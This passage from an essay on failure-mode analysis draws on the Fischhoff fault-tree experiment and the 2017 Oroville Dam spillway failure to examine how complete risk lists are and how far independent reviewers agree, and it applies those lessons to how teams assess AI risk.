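Experimental evidence suggests that people reading a finished list often do not notice when something important is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people fault trees for a car that fails to start. The trees sorted the possible causes into four to eight branches, and people judged how much each branch contributed. When the researchers left branches out, the causes on them belonged under "all other problems".

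Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of failures in the full tree fall under "all other problems" and 40 per cent fall under the battery and fuel system together. Removing the battery and fuel branches should raise "all other problems" to 50 per cent. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people moved far too little of the probability to the remaining category, and so treated the shortened tree as more complete than it was.

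This finding matters for lists that end with a catch-all category, as nuclear lists of initiating events do, because people may give too little weight to a category that contains nothing specific to imagine. It also supports FERC's rule about brainstorming before looking at earlier lists, since an old list may make its own gaps hard to see.

The experiment also showed that people judged a branch more important when they saw it as two branches. This may have affected the ammonia team that divided the truck accident into four causes, though that team may equally have found causes that the others missed. For a team with a numerical limit, this effect works against the one described earlier, in which finer descriptions push each failure below the limit. With either effect, the outcome depends on how somebody divided the failures. The experiment used a car that won't start, which is a much simpler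 problem than a dam or an AI agent, so it does not show how large either bias would be in a professional review.

### What reviewers had written about Oroville

The 2017 spillway failure at Oroville Dam shows how a team can identify a failure and still not prepare for it. On 7 February, water entered cracks and joints in the concrete floor of the main spillway chute, lifted part of the floor, and eroded the weak rock underneath. Managers limited releases through the damaged chute, partly to protect a power plant from flooding, and the lake rose until it ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The hillside below eroded so quickly that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave.

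Oroville had been through three potential failure mode analyses. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), a group of outside experts who investigated the incident, concluded that the 2014 reviewers had essentially identified both failures. The reviewers had ruled them out, largely because they thought the failures were unlikely to release the water stored in the reservoir.

That judgement may have been correct for the chute. The broken chute did not empty the reservoir, but without it the operators could not control the lake as planned. FERC's wider definition of failure would now make it harder to exclude the chute from the assessment for the same reason.

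The reviewers also had little basis for judging the chute. None of the three teams included a specialist in spillway design or spillway failures, and the forensic team found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the chute's design and construction. Its floor had cracked almost immediately after construction, and large amounts of water ran from the drains below. Engineers at first thought this unusual but soon considered it normal. The owner, the California Department of Water Resources, treated later repairs as routine maintenance, so it did not seek regulators' approval for them.

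The 2014 report gives a different reason for dropping the emergency spillway. It says erosion working back from the river to the spillway "was not considered credible", and cites the distance of about three-quarters of a mile (1.2 kilometres), the strength of the rock, and the lack of erosion at the end of the main spillway.

The claim about the rock was wrong, and the owner's files had held evidence against it for more than 50 years. A 1962 geology report described deep, irregular weathering and warned that weathered rock would erode faster. The final geology report of 1970 left out the detailed borehole logs, and its opening description sounded much more favourable. In 2005, after outside groups questioned the spillway's safety, one of the department's geologists concluded that the bedrock would not erode, although the attached logs showed deep weathering at the crest. A 2009 study assumed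 only 3 to 4 feet (about a metre) of erodible material on the hillside, but its own table of boreholes listed soil and weathered rock as deep as 36.5 feet (11 metres).

FERC received the 2005 memorandum but, as far as the forensic team knows, did not notice the contradiction. The 2014 reviewers generally accepted the same account of the rock. Their report listed favourable factors and gave a written reason for ruling out the failure, as dam guidance recommends, but that reason relied on a summary that nobody had properly checked against the boreholes. The forensic team advises reviewers to examine the evidence with particular care when they rule out a failure largely because of one factor.

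### What a chain of events can leave out

The forensic team also criticises potential failure mode analysis itself. It considers the method very useful and probably adequate for most dams, but argues that describing failure as a single chain of events can oversimplify how parts interact in large or complex systems. The method also doesn't explicitly cover how an organisation's culture and decision-making could contribute to a failure.

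Both points apply to Oroville. The chute's failure alone did not lead to the evacuation. Managers also had to weigh the risks of using the damaged chute, using the untested emergency spillway and flooding the power plant. When they reduced the flow through the chute on 10 February, the water level at the power plant was already falling. Several of the people involved were surprised when investigators later told them this. An event tree could include the managers' decision, but a team reviewing concrete and rock would have had little reason to think of it.

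The forensic team recommends comparing the method with those of other industries and adding to it where necessary, but does not offer a replacement that would find everything. Shebl and colleagues similarly write that teams may have to accept that they cannot capture every expected failure. Lauridsen and colleagues could quantify differences between the ammonia teams' input data, but could describe differences in completeness only in words. A team can show that its list is longer than another team's or that it covers past incidents, but it cannot tell from either result how much is still missing.

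### Agreement among people who assess AI

Most comparisons of AI risk estimates begin after someone has chosen the scenario. SaferAI's cyber models and the preprint on loss of control each start from one list, so neither measures how much of that list a second team would have reproduced. The closest comparison is between SaferAI's human and simulated experts, who sometimes disagreed widely. Both groups estimated the same steps of the same attack, just as the ammonia teams estimated the same accidents, so the result is evidence about the estimates but not about how teams select scenarios.

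SaferAI's human experts also discussed their answers before revising them, a procedure called a modified Delphi process. Discussion can correct misunderstandings about what a question means, which were a large problem in ASSURANCE. But it can also make estimates converge because one person argues well, so the answers given before it better measure independent disagreement.

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to find the source of a disagreement than words such as "significantly" do. ASSURANCE supports this argument. Its coordinators could trace part of a 20,000-fold difference to assumptions about one pipe because the teams had broken their calculations into parts. If the teams had written only "unlikely", the difference might have stayed hidden.

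Teams can also disagree because they use different methods. The European Code of Practice tells companies to use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Two companies could therefore follow the Code with different methods and get very different results. The ammonia team that counted faults, for example, produced a ranking that was nearly the reverse of the other teams'.

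A direct test of whether teams select the same failures would be fairly simple. Several teams would list failure modes for the same AI agent without contact, using the same documents and definition of harm. Outsiders would then match the entries and publish the overlap, including failures that a team had considered and rejected. Suppose two teams each list 40 failures. If they share 32, the calculation used for the hospital lists gives a total of 50, with 2 missing from both lists. If they share only 8, it gives 200, with 128 missing. The teams should not use the same language model to suggest failures, because they would then tend to miss the same ones and their lists would look more complete than they are.

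Even if review teams agreed, their judgements would still have to be checked against events. Murray and colleagues write that risk models are hard to validate because there is little data on harm directly linked to AI. They mention biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years limits how high the true rate of attacks can be. But if attacks happen at random at a constant rate, ten years without one would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 a year, or about one every three years.

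### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Agreeing on assumptions in advance has the clearest support, because ASSURANCE measured the spread in teams' results before and after they did so. The teams' results moved closer together but did not necessarily become more accurate. Reviewers can agree on a false assumption, as they did at Oroville when they wrongly judged the rock to be sound. Shared assumptions, such as the length of a pipe or the permissions of an AI agent, are most useful when somebody has checked them against the actual system.

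The case for mixed teams rests mostly on common sense. Both hospital teams were mixed, so comparing them doesn't show how doctors alone would have done. Having a second team did help, because combining the two lists raised the number of failures from 50 to 83, although neither list included missed doses. For a project as large as Oroville, the forensic team suggests separate groups of specialists for different parts. A spillway engineer might have asked how the chute was built, but nobody has tested whether separate groups find more failures.

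Independent review has produced mixed results. SaferAI's reviewer caught all the planted errors, but those errors were in the written text, and omissions are harder to see. Shebl and colleagues asked 56 hospital staff who had not taken part to comment on the two teams' work. Only three replied, and one of them pointed out failures missing from that work, including not checking for allergies. Reputable outside consultants had repeatedly evaluated Oroville Dam without recognising the danger.

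The forensic team therefore wants periodic reviews that examine the complete records of a dam's design, construction and performance in more depth than the reviews FERC requires every five years. FERC (2020) published a panel's examination of FERC's oversight of Oroville, including the failure mode analyses, with recommendations for other projects. The California Department of Water Resources received a new risk analysis from independent consultants the same year. These responses are sensible, but they do not measure how many more failures a deeper review finds.

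Written reasons did not prevent the mistake at Oroville, but they let investigators trace it through four decades of documents. They would probably help more if each reason named the evidence that could overturn it. If the reason is "the rock is competent", the next team may simply copy it, but they can check "no borehole below the crest shows more than 4 feet of weathered rock" against the borehole records. None of the comparisons tested whether teams that write such reasons make better decisions about what to exclude.

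Checking a list against incidents has exposed a serious gap, the missed doses. Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams use audits and incident reports when first drawing up a list. They did not have the teams repeat the analysis with those reports, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also warn that the results soon go out of date as hospitals change their guidelines and equipment. An AI developer that replaces its models every few months would have to repeat the check more often than a hospital would.

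Incident records also contain nothing about a part that has never been used. No water had flowed over Oroville's emergency spillway before February 2017, so no incident report could have contradicted the 2014 review, although the boreholes could have.
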